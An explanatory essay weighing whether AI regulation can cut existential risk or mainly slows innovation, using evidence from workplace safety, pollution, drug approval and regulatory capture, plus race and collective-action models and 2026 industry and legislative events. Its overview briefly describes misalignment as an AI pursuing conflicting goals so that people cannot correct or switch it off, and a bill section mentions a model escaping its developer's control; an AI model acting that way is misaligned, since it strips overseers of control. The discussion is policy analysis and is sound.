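# Can regulation reduce existential risk from AI, or does it mainly slow innovation? The evidence from other industries

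## What is being asked, and what would count as an answer

Regulating artificial intelligence (AI) means making and enforcing binding rules on how companies build, test, sell and use AI systems. Governments have long regulated other technologies that can kill people, such as aircraft, medicines and nuclear reactors. Some researchers and company leaders believe that advanced AI could cause human extinction, which greatly raises the stakes of an old dispute about regulation. Supporters of AI rules cite industries where they say rules made dangerous products safe, while opponents cite industries where rules raised costs, delayed useful inventions and did little for safety.

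Supporters of regulation claim that rules reduce harm that competing firms would otherwise cause, while opponents claim that rules hold back useful technology. *Why do we have government regulations, and how can we improve them*, an explainer from the Washington think tank Brookings, bases the case for rules partly on two ideas from economics. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it, as when a factory poisons a river and a fishery downstream loses its fish. A collective action problem arises when each party does better by acting for itself, though all would do better if everyone showed restraint. For example, each crew in an open fishing ground gains by catching more, but together the crews use up the fish they all depend on.

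The same rule can both reduce risk and slow innovation. Suppose a government requires long trials before anyone may sell a new heart drug. The trials block one drug that would have killed 1,000 patients, but they also delay by two years a good drug that would have saved 300 patients a year. The rule prevents 1,000 deaths, and the delay leads to 600. If the good drug would have saved 600 patients a year, the delay would lead to 1,200 deaths, and the rule would do more harm than good even though it blocked the lethal drug.

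### Regulation and its forms

A regulation is a binding rule that a public authority sets for how firms make, test, sell or use a product, and enforces with penalties or by refusing permission. The US National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* likewise separates binding commands from voluntary guidelines. The difference matters for AI because the European Union has a binding AI Act, while the United States has no comprehensive federal statute and relies partly on a voluntary risk framework (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026, *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*).

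*A Taxonomy of Regulatory Forms* (Xie and Pérez, 2018) sorts rules into 36 categories. Five forms and one alternative cover most of the dispute.

A **prescriptive standard** names the design, material or procedure that a firm must use, such as a particular type of valve. An inspector can check compliance quickly. But the firm can't use something better, and the valve may be only loosely related to the accidents that worried the regulator. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre, argues that such standards often discourage or even outlaw new ways of complying.

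A **performance standard** sets a result that a product must achieve in a test and leaves the maker to choose how. For example, a building code may require that everyone inside can get out within a set time, but let the architect decide how to arrange the doors and stairs. Because the harm itself is hard to measure, regulators often fall back on a proxy test, which measures something easier, such as whether a sofa fabric resists a small flame. A product can pass a proxy test and still be dangerous if the link between the test and the harm is weak.

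**Pre-market approval** forbids the sale or use of a product until a regulator has judged it safe enough. In the United States, for example, the maker of a prescription drug must submit clinical results to the Food and Drug Administration, which weighs the drug's benefits against its risks. A product therefore stays off the market while its safety is in doubt, whereas under most other forms of regulation a firm may sell until someone shows that it has broken a rule.

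Under **required safety management**, a firm must study its own hazards, write a plan and follow it. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) uses food safety as one of its cases. A food plant has to work out where contamination could enter, choose its own controls and keep records. This approach suits a regulator who knows less about the process than the firm does. But the National Academies point out that an agency without the expertise to judge a plan will struggle to tell a good one from mere paperwork.

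**Disclosure** rules require a firm to publish information, such as nutrition labels on food, but don't otherwise restrict what it does. These rules work only if buyers, workers or neighbours act on the information, or if collecting it makes managers notice a problem they had ignored.

**Liability after the fact** lets people sue, or the state impose a penalty, once harm has happened. The National Academies count liability as a form of regulation because the prospect of paying changes conduct beforehand, as when building staff put out wet-floor signs to stop people slipping. It is still useful to treat liability as the alternative to rules, because many opponents of regulation want to rely on courts instead.

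Liability deters only firms that expect to pay. An article on job safety from Econlib, an economics website, notes that asbestos lawsuits came several decades after workers first breathed the fibres. *Regulation Works* (2026) describes thirty-four years of resistance by the tobacco industry after an official report stated that smoking caused lung cancer. Cigarette makers could defeat individual smokers in court by arguing that the smokers had accepted the risk. American states had more success when they sued for the cost of treating sick smokers. Mississippi sued first, in 1994, and forty-six states had reached a settlement by 1998. A firm may also cause more damage than it could pay for, which lawyers call being judgment-proof. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) examines whether frontier AI companies will be judgment-proof. Any company would be if the harm left no courts or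 claimants.

### Existential risk from AI

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects, for example under a tyranny that nobody could ever remove. A war that killed a tenth of humanity would be a catastrophe but not an existential one, because survivors could rebuild. People who worry about existential risk from AI usually describe two routes. The first is misuse, in which people deliberately use a capable system for mass harm, for instance to design a pathogen or seize power. The second is misalignment, in which the system itself pursues goals that conflict with human interests and people lose the ability to correct it or switch it off. Rules aimed at either route would mostly apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time.

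We can't tell whether a rule reduced existential risk by counting catastrophes before and after it, because we would see no extinction either if the rule had worked or if the danger had never been real. The evidence has to come from other industries, which means choosing a reference class, the set of past cases used to predict a new one. Aircraft, mattresses and nuclear reactors are candidates, but how well any of them fits AI is disputed.

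### Two things to measure

The effect of a rule on harm and its effect on innovation need separate measurements. Crossing them gives four combinations.

| | Innovation not slowed | Innovation slowed |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm reduced** | A cap on pollution that lets each plant find its own way to cut emissions | Drug trials that stop a lethal medicine and delay a good one |
| **Harm not reduced** | An order to do what every firm already does | A required valve design that is no safer than others and shuts out new designs |

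The American acid rain programme comes close to the top left cell. Congress capped power plants' total emissions in 1990 and let plants trade allowances. Brookings credits the programme with a 30% cut in acid rain and 20,000 to 50,000 fewer deaths a year, at a cost about 83% below the original forecast. But a single verdict of success would hide a flaw. Morgenstern (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation*, reports a study of the year 2002 which found that trading moved pollution towards the more populous eastern states. Health damage was several billion dollars higher than if each plant had kept to its own allocation. This finding concerns only the trading, so the cap itself may still have done a great deal of good.

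Different harms can also need to be measured separately. American regulators issued one rule to cut several toxic releases from pulp and paper mills. In research that Morgenstern summarises, chloroform fell almost exactly as the Environmental Protection Agency had predicted, benzene and similar compounds fell by about half the predicted amount, and fine particles showed no significant fall. Whether the rule worked therefore depends on the pollutant. People can also reduce a rule's benefit through risk offsetting, the tendency to take more risk when a rule makes them safer. For example, a driver with better brakes may follow the next car more closely. A fair measure of harm therefore has to include what people do after the rule takes effect.

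Regulation can affect at least three aspects of innovation: its rate, its direction and who does it. A fuel-economy rule might change the direction but not the rate, by shifting engineers' work from faster engines to more efficient ones. A licensing rule with heavy paperwork might leave the number of new products unchanged but move all the work into large firms that can afford compliance departments. Those firms can benefit from such a rule. Brookings lists rules that favour established companies at the expense of new entrants as one form of regulatory capture, in which a regulator's decisions shift towards the interests of the firms it regulates.

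### Three strengths of the sceptical claim

"Regulation doesn't work" can mean three different things, and evidence against one of them may leave the others standing.

The boldest version is that rules do not reduce harm. *Abolishing OSHA*, from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues this about the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety agency founded in 1970. It says that work deaths were already declining before the agency existed, that no evidence shows OSHA significantly reduced injuries, and that workers' compensation and lawsuits provide most of the protection. Leeth (2012), in *OSHA's Role in Promoting Occupational Safety and Health*, finds that deaths and injuries fell over the agency's first forty years but that OSHA was not the major cause. OSHA could still have been a minor cause, so a reader could accept Leeth's findings and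 reject Cato's claim.

A more moderate sceptic accepts that rules reduce harm but objects to their cost. Viscusi (2006), in *Regulation of Health, Safety, and Environmental Risks*, argues that regulatory policies often have an inordinately high cost per life saved. He judges that cost against the extra pay workers accept for riskier jobs. Suppose, with invented figures, that workers accept an extra $1,000 a year for a job that adds a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of death. Ten thousand such workers together receive $10 million for one expected death, and economists call that sum the value of a statistical life. A rule that costs $100 million per life saved is ten times as expensive as the workers' choices would justify, and the money might save more lives elsewhere. Answering this objection requires knowing a rule's cost as well as its effect on deaths.

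The last version concerns AI alone. A person can believe that aviation rules made flying safer and still expect rules for AI to turn out badly. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* imagines a company that needs an agency to approve its risk assessment before it can launch a model. The essay warns that such rules will almost certainly target the wrong things and so draw effort away from work that would make systems safer. It presents its stories as archetypes more than predictions. *AI Regulation is Unsafe* argues that governments have little incentive to care about long-term global costs and strong incentives to push AI forward for their own purposes. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI) gives a further reason, which is that regulators tend to manage the risks they already know. Its example is the early rule that put a man with a flag in front of a motor car, which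 made sense to officials used to runaway horses.

Regulation's success in other industries is evidence against this last version only to the extent that AI resembles those industries. The other two versions can be tested more directly because people have measured the effects of many older rules, although those measurements have their own difficulty.

### The counterfactual

The counterfactual is what would have happened without the rule. A rule's effect on deaths in a given year is the counterfactual number of deaths minus the actual number, and only the actual number is ever recorded.

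In a hypothetical industry, 1,000 workers die in one year, and deaths then fall by 5% a year because machinery is improving. Five years later, the annual figure is 774, and the government introduces a safety rule. After another five years, it is 599. The rule had no effect, because the 5% annual decline would have produced the same fall without it. A minister could still truthfully announce that deaths have fallen by 23% since the rule. The table compares this case with two others that have the same starting point.

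| What the rule does | Deaths when it begins | Deaths five years later | Deaths five years later without it | Deaths prevented in that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 774 | 599 | 599 | 0 |
| Speeds up an existing fall | 774 | 539 | 599 | 60 |
| Holds back a 5% yearly rise | 774 | 774 | 988 | 214 |

A before-and-after comparison can make a rule look more or less effective than it was. Even the rule that saved the most lives may be followed by no visible improvement, if deaths would otherwise have risen.

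US workplace deaths illustrate this problem. The CDC's *Achievements in Public Health, 1900-1999* reports a fall from 37 deaths per 100,000 workers in 1933 to 4 in 1997. OSHA, the federal workplace safety regulator, was created a little past the middle of that period. Viscusi (2024) adds that accident rates at home and deaths at work were declining long before any government regulation, though car deaths had risen overall. Econlib (2022) printed a graph of workplace deaths from 1933 to 1993 and invited readers to guess from the curve when OSHA began. It hinted that rising real incomes explained the decline, on the theory that richer workers demand safer jobs.

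The puzzle is a good reason not to credit OSHA with the whole decline, but it doesn't show that OSHA had no effect. One reader replied that computing power per dollar also follows a nearly straight line, yet nobody concludes that the transistor made no difference; a trend may need a series of new efforts to continue. Another reader answered that going from no rules to some rules ought to leave a visible mark. That reply would be strong if OSHA had introduced the first rules, but it was not the first body to enforce workplace safety standards.

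The CDC reports that death rates in coal mining fell by about half between 1966–1970 and 1971–1975. A 1969 Act had set mandatory standards for all mines and greatly expanded inspectors' powers. The sharp fall is better evidence than a gradual decline, because slowly rising incomes can't easily explain such a large drop in so short a time. But it is still a before-and-after comparison, and the CDC warns that the data link a fall in deaths to a specific measure only in some instances.

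A retrospective evaluation is a study of what a rule did after it took effect, unlike the forecast made when the government adopted it. Morgenstern calls a credible counterfactual the most demanding part of such a study. The simplest way to construct one is to extend the old trend, as in the invented example. A stronger method, which the paper-mill researchers used, is to compare regulated firms with similar unregulated ones. If emissions fall from 100 to 60 at regulated mills and from 100 to 80 at the others, the estimated effect of the rule is the extra fall of 20, not the full 40. The estimate will be wrong if emissions in the two groups would have diverged without the rule, or if the rule pushes customers from regulated mills to unregulated ones and so changes the emissions of both.

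The missing number is harder to estimate for innovation. Coroners record deaths, but no one records the products that firms abandoned because of a rule or the inventions that a rule prompted. Researchers have to infer both from evidence such as patents and product launches, again by comparing firms that face the rule with firms that don't.

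## The case for regulation: competing firms cannot be careful alone

Supporters of AI regulation usually begin by claiming that without it, competing companies would take less care than their own managers would like. The claim rests on five premises, and critics dispute each one.

1. *Care costs a firm time or money.* Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, point out that a careful AI company pays for extra testing and for research on a system's social effects, and may have to give up a profitable product. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, reply that some policies reduce risk without meaningfully slowing innovation. They want governments to build up the capacity to regulate now and to use it only if the need becomes clear. That would cost companies little, but it would also demand little care from them in the meantime.

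2. *Rivals gain from the careful firm's delay.* The first company to sell a technology can win customers who later find it hard to switch, and can hire scarce researchers. But a later entrant can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. Askell and colleagues concede that the advantage of being first may be weak or absent in AI, in which case companies have less reason to hurry.

3. *Most of the harm falls on outsiders.* A failed AI system could hurt people who never bought it, and the company has no commercial reason to count their losses in full. Existential risk complicates this premise, because extinction would kill the company's owners and staff too. They would still bear only a tiny share of the total loss, and managers who think a disaster unlikely may give even that share little weight.

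4. *Firms cannot enforce a private agreement to be careful.* Companies can't easily see inside each other's laboratories, and competition law may prevent them from agreeing to slow down together. On the other hand, companies that deal with each other for years can punish a cheat, and some industries have policed themselves.

5. *A binding rule changes the payoffs for every firm.* A payoff is what a firm gains or loses overall. If all firms must take care, a careful firm no longer falls behind. But a rule binds only the firms within a government's reach, and it helps only if the regulator can tell careful firms from careless ones. Askell and colleagues add that AI companies can relocate fairly easily, so countries might compete for them by offering weak rules.

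### A worked example

Suppose, using invented figures, that two firms compete for a market worth 100. If both take care, or neither does, each wins half. If only one takes care, it reaches the market late and wins 20, while the other wins 80. Taking care costs a firm 5. Each careless firm adds 5 percentage points to the chance of a disaster that would cost each firm 100.

| | Firm B is careful | Firm B is careless |
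|---|---|---|
| **Firm A is careful** | 45 each | A gets 10, B gets 75 |
| **Firm A is careless** | A gets 75, B gets 10 | 40 each |

Two firms that take the same approach each get 50. If both are careful, each pays 5 for care. If both are careless, each loses 10 on average, because it faces a 10% chance of losing 100. If only firm A is careful, it gets 20, pays 5 for care and loses another 5 on average to the risk that firm B creates. Firm B gets 80 and loses 5 on average to the same risk.

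Whatever firm B does, firm A gains 30 by being careless. It gets 75 instead of 45 if B is careful, and 40 instead of 10 if B is careless. B faces the same choice, so both firms are careless and get 40 each, although each would get 45 if both were careful. People outside the two firms do worse still. If the disaster would cost them 10,000, they are exposed to an average loss of 1,000, while the firms together save 10 on care.

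If a firm expects to lose more than 30 in penalties for being careless, it will choose to be careful instead. Both firms then take care, neither pays the penalty, and each gets 45. A company that cares only about profit could therefore sincerely ask for a rule that binds both it and its rival.

The result depends on the figures. A firm that was careful alone would lose nothing if it still won half the market, because the 5 it spent on care would equal the 5 it saved in expected losses. If a disaster would cost each firm more than 700, a firm's own expected loss would outweigh the gain from speed, and it would be careful without any law. Much of the disagreement about AI therefore concerns what managers believe about the danger. A manager who thinks carelessness adds a hundredth of a percentage point to the risk will behave very differently from one who thinks it adds five points.

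### Why fines and lawsuits may not be enough

Regulators don't catch every offence. If they catch a careless firm 20% of the time, the fine has to exceed 150 before the firm expects to lose more than the 30 it gains by being careless. That is more than the disaster would cost the firm, and more than the whole market is worth. A firm that owns only 100 can't pay it. It can expect to lose at most 20% of 100, or 20, so carelessness still leaves it 10 better off.

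Fines proposed in the US Congress raise a similar problem, because they would be small relative to the revenue of the largest companies. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes a draft federal bill with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day for large frontier developers. The draft counts a risk as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The smallest company it covers has revenue of $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum fine for one violation would take about 70% of its daily revenue. For a company with revenue of $50 billion a year, or about $137 million a day, the same fine would take less than 1%.

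Lawsuits have the same weakness, because a firm that can't pay for the harm it might cause has too little reason to prevent it. In the example, a careless firm adds 5 percentage points to the chance of disaster, so a court would have to award damages of more than 600 to cancel the gain of 30. If the firm could pay only 200, it would expect to lose 10, which is less than it gains. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this limit in 1984, when he compared liability with safety regulation, and again in 1986 in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. Compulsory insurance would raise the amount available, but Askell and colleagues note that a large enough disaster could also exceed what an insurer could pay.

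Because of these limits, some people propose that firms should need permission in advance. Suppose that a regulator inspects both products before launch and keeps any product it finds careless off the market. A firm that is caught loses its sales, even if it has no money to pay a penalty. If the regulator catches carelessness every time, a careless firm gets nothing, so care is better. If the regulator catches it only 20% of the time, a careless firm with a careful rival gets 75 in the other 80% of cases, an average of 60, which still beats the 45 it would get from care. The regulator has to catch carelessness more than 40% of the time for care to be the better choice, so permission in advance still requires a competent inspector.

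Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has asked for a power of this kind. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory outside testing and an agency that could block dangerous models. He based the proposal on American aircraft inspection, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The bill that Anthropic later drafted is much narrower. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the Department of Commerce could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge that it foreseeably threatened, in the near term, to kill or seriously injure over 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Under pre-market approval, by contrast, a company could not launch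 a model until a regulator was satisfied.

### A competitor beyond the rule's reach

Now suppose that firm B is in another country and the rule binds only firm A. Firm A takes care and gets 10, while B stays careless and gets 75. Without the rule, each would have got 40. The premise that a binding rule changes the payoffs for every firm no longer holds, although the other four do.

The rule still does some good in this example, because it cuts the chance of disaster from 10% to 5%. But A loses 30 and will press its government to repeal the rule. The benefit would also disappear if B used its larger market share to build something more dangerous. A government has some power over a foreign firm that wants to sell to its citizens, because it can make care a condition of sale. Otherwise it needs an agreement with the other government, like the one countries reached on chemicals that damage the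 ozone layer.

China is the competitor that American AI companies mention most often. Amodei wants Congress to require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to improve the next one. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports his estimate that American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A 90-day wait is about half of a six-month lead, and companies would face it again with every major advance. The real delay could be shorter, because researchers could keep working with older models. Amodei combines his proposal with restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan an attempt to preserve American dominance.

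### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's system works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

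A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The model's predicted outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *se* more to the team than losing to an equally safe rival, so the expected gain is ε*se*/μ. But if the team wins, disaster is now more likely by ε. Since the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, its expected loss is ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, which happens at *s* = μ/(*en*). If μ is at least *en*, every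 team chooses complete safety.

Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
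| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Enmity raises the danger, and in these cases so do extra teams. A larger μ lowers it, because skill then matters more than cutting corners. With μ = 2, two hostile teams that know nothing about capabilities would take every precaution. When μ is large and each team knows only its own capability, however, extra teams can reduce the danger, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

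More surprisingly, teams in the race model are safest when none of them knows any team's capability, even its own. A leader who knows that a rival is close behind has a reason to cut precautions, while a leader who knows it is far ahead can take them with less risk of losing. This matters for disclosure rules. In November 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, published its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents the figures as a step towards shared limits. A company already knows its own progress, so it learns only about its rivals from such figures. In the model, that knowledge can lower or raise the danger. For two teams with an enmity of 0.5 and μ = 1, the chance of disaster falls from 56% to 42%, but for two teams with an enmity of 1 and μ = 2, it rises from 33% to 42%.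 Publishing safety practices is different, because a company that can see its rivals taking precautions has less to fear from taking them itself.

The percentages follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts for real companies. The model has one winner and one finishing line, and it leaves out customers, courts and regulators. Askell and colleagues suggest that AI companies may instead be in an endless race to stay ahead. They would still have a reason to cut corners, especially when the leaders were close together.

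### When firms cooperate without a rule

Askell and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI when they wrote their paper, ask when firms would be careful without outside pressure. In their analysis, a firm chooses care if it expects to gain more from care than from carelessness, given the probability *p* that its rival will be careful. In the worked example, firm A expects to gain 45*p* + 10(1 − *p*) from care and 75*p* + 40(1 − *p*) from carelessness, which is 30 more for every value of *p*. Even if firm A were certain that its rival would be careful, it would still choose carelessness, because it could exploit the rival's restraint.

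Besides trust, they identify four things that make cooperation more likely: a larger gain for firms when everyone is careful, a larger loss when nobody is, a smaller loss for a careful firm if its rival cheats, and a smaller gain for the cheat. In 2018, for instance, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to building highly capable AI before it did. Such a promise makes a careful leader less likely to be overtaken, so the leader has less to lose by taking care, provided that its managers believe the promise.

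Cooperation is also easier to sustain when firms deal with each other repeatedly. If the two firms compete over many rounds and one act of cheating ends all cooperation, the cheat gains 30 once and then loses 5 in every later round, getting 40 instead of 45. Cheating is therefore worthwhile only if the firm expects fewer than six more rounds, and firms in a slow-moving industry can usually expect many. Askell and colleagues warn that rapid progress could make AI more like a single round, since one company might gain a lead that rivals never recover.

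One explanation for why drug companies don't cut safety to the minimum is that regulation, liability, customers and industry bodies already make carelessness expensive. Self-regulation has a mixed record. People generally consider the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an American industry body that inspects nuclear plants, more successful than Responsible Care, a programme run by chemical companies. One likely reason is that the nuclear body has an agreement with a government regulator that can impose sanctions. If so, its success supports private standards backed by a public authority more than it supports private standards alone.

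### What AI companies said and did in 2026

Anthropic's behaviour fits the argument well. In February, Semafor reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A firm in the worked example would make the same choice if it were willing to take care but unwilling to get 10 while its rival got 75.

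In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to slow AI development. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, records the objection that the industry was asking Washington to stop work the industry could stop itself. The collective action reply is that each company could stop but would lose by stopping alone.

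In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives could drive a "race to the bottom" and make the risks of AI more acute. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments then seek a global agreement. He thought some agreements between companies would be legally difficult without government support. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed with his call to slow down, although Elon Musk of xAI added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead hold back new capabilities from the public. Outsiders could see whether a company was holding back a product much more easily than they could see what it was doing in its laboratory.

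In June, OpenAI published its own plan for federal rules, which Khan (2026) analysed in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Reuters reported in September that the company was calling for mandatory national regulation. In its November post, OpenAI complained that it had to make serious safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards. It argued that shared standards would keep more cautious companies from falling behind.

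Critics say established companies make these requests because they want rules that burden new competitors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that there is a race to the bottom but objects to Anthropic setting the terms while it was leading the race and preparing to go public. President Trump asked in a post when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would ruin them (quoted in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). Airlines and aircraft makers did ask for federal rules in 1926, but they expected the rules to help their business.

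The details of Anthropic's proposals partly answer the charge. Its framework covers only companies that train very large models and either have AI revenue above $500 million a year or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. A start-up would be exempt until it became very large, but a company just above the threshold would have to pay for the same audits as much richer rivals. Amodei also wants to keep existing civil liability, so a company that followed the AI rules would still have to pay for harm caused by its negligence, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). A company that wanted regulation merely to protect itself would be unlikely to ask for that.

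Leading companies would ask for regulation under either explanation, so their requests don't show which is right. Restraint that puts a company at a disadvantage is better evidence. In September, OpenAI temporarily stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, at what it called a "real competitive cost". At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) listed steps that Anthropic had taken on its own, including a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model. These actions suggest that the concern is more than a sales tactic, but they are also evidence against the claim that competing firms cannot be careful alone.

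Amodei himself thinks that competition can encourage care. He describes a "race to the top", in which a responsible practice attracts recruits to Anthropic and rivals then copy it. This probably works best for inexpensive practices that outsiders can see, such as publishing a risk report. Better recruiting is less likely to make up for a year of lost sales. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta went further in September and, according to ETV Bharat, implied that the industry needed no general slowdown. He pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

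But the delays of 2026 were short. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic and OpenAI also kept releasing advanced models during the autumn, as the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол* notes, and Google released four between mid-October and mid-November. Companies have shown that they will give up some weeks of progress without being required to, but none has yet shown that it would let its competitors overtake it.

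Congress may decide whether AI companies have to be careful. The proposed Frontier Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk", but it had not yet had a committee hearing in September, as Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Democrats won both houses in the November elections, but President Trump rejects a slowdown. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support in both parties for rules on frontier models but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain.

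## The case against: why regulators may fail or do harm

In the worked example, a large enough penalty made both firms careful, which left them and the public better off. That result depended on a government that could recognise a careless firm, would choose the right penalty and wanted to enforce it. Critics of regulation doubt all three. A market failure means that companies left alone will do badly, but a rule helps only if the regulator does better, and regulators also have limited knowledge and interests of their own.

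Economists call the resulting losses government failure, which Broughel defines in *Rules for Robots* as market inefficiencies that government itself causes. Broughel is an economist at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. One of his examples is occupational licensing, which keeps people out of a trade and raises prices, often with little gain in quality or safety. He wants a government to prove that a serious and widespread problem exists before it makes any rule, define the result it wants, and list and rank several remedies, including doing nothing. The same standard applies to critics of regulation, since a regulator's faults don't prove that an unregulated market would do better. The case against regulation therefore depends largely on how each kind of failure works and how often it happens.

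### Capture

Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) is the best-known account of how industries bend regulation to their own ends. He argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". An industry can use the government's power to compel people, which no company has, to obtain subsidies, keep out new rivals, handicap substitute products or fix prices. Stigler thought most industries would rather have barriers to entry than cash, because new firms would rush in to share a subsidy. He estimated that American oil import quotas cost consumers $5 billion a year, although $2.5 billion in cash would have pleased the industry just as much.

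Voters put up with this because each loses so little. The $5 billion came to $25 for each of about 200 million Americans, while a small number of refiners shared the gains. ProMarket (2021) traces this idea to the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that small, compact groups organise more easily than large, scattered ones. Stigler's reply to supporters of regulation is, in effect, that consumers trying to influence the government face a collective action problem too, just as competing firms do.

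He noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not allowed a single new major carrier since its creation in 1938. Truckers were filing more than 5,000 applications a year for new licences while the number of licensed carriers fell. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains.

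Stigler also compared truck weight limits across the states in the early 1930s. Limits were tighter where railway journeys were short, which is where trucks compete best with trains, and he took this as a sign of the railways' influence. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that railway journeys may be longer in thinly populated states, where heavy trucks endanger fewer people, so a regulator who cared only about safety might have set the same limits.

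The best counterexample to Stigler's theory is the wave of American environmental and consumer rules that industry opposed and failed to stop. Economists softened the theory in response to such cases. Sam Peltzman, a colleague of Stigler's, argued in 1976 that regulators seek support from several groups at once, so an industry gets only part of what it wants. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports Peltzman's view that a rule can improve health or safety and still favour large firms. Established drug companies can afford approval costs that small innovators can't, and many smaller American banks closed or sold up after the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 imposed expensive rules to make banks safer. This version is easier to believe than Stigler's, but its objection to regulation is more about competition than safety.

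Capture can also mean that an agency goes easy on the firms it inspects. Carrigan and Coglianese note that many people blamed overly compliant regulators for the mortgage crisis, the Gulf of Mexico oil spill and the Fukushima nuclear accident. For existential risk, lenient inspection is the more worrying kind of capture, because it leaves the hazard in place while giving it official approval.

### Rules for a technology nobody understands yet

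John Cochrane, an economist at the Hoover Institution, uses the printing press to illustrate how little regulators know. Managerial Econ's *Fabulous essay on the history of trying to regulate technology* (2024) reproduces the passage. Martin Luther used the press to publish pamphlets that the Catholic Church regarded as misinformation, and the Church censored them where it could. A century of disastrous warfare followed the Reformation, but nobody at the time foresaw it, so a regulator of printing would not have known what to prevent.

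In *Cochrane's Law*, chandsooran reports that Cochrane concludes governments shouldn't regulate AI until they have experience of its effects and drawbacks. Cochrane expects free competition in civil society, the media and universities to deal with any ill effects, as it did with earlier technologies. Stanford HAI's *The Digitalist Papers* quotes him as writing that "it is AI regulation, not AI, that threatens democracy". He was still making similar arguments in 2026, when he criticised a statement by economists on steering AI and discussed it on the Cato Institute podcast *AI Must We Act Now*.

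Ignorance can support the opposite conclusion. The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI, Society, and Democracy* quotes Cochrane's chosen opponent, the economist Daron Acemoglu, who also believes that disrupting a complex society has unforeseen consequences. Acemoglu infers that the next wave of disruption urgently needs more attention. Which of them is right depends largely on whether people can correct a mistake after discovering it, as they could with a flood of fake videos but not with human extinction. Broughel prefers to wait and see with most AI risks. He concedes that waiting may not work for existential ones, but presumes that early signs of trouble would appear first.

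Some rules also require less foresight than Cochrane's argument assumes. *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many in the Bush* (Salib, 2025) defends two state bills, California's SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act. Both applied only to companies that spent more than $100 million on training. Under RAISE, such a company would have to publish a safety plan and take appropriate precautions against disasters that could kill over 100 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Legislators did not have to predict which precautions would work, because each company would choose its own. But if the companies don't understand their systems either, their plans may be of little use.

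### Blame for accidents but not for delay

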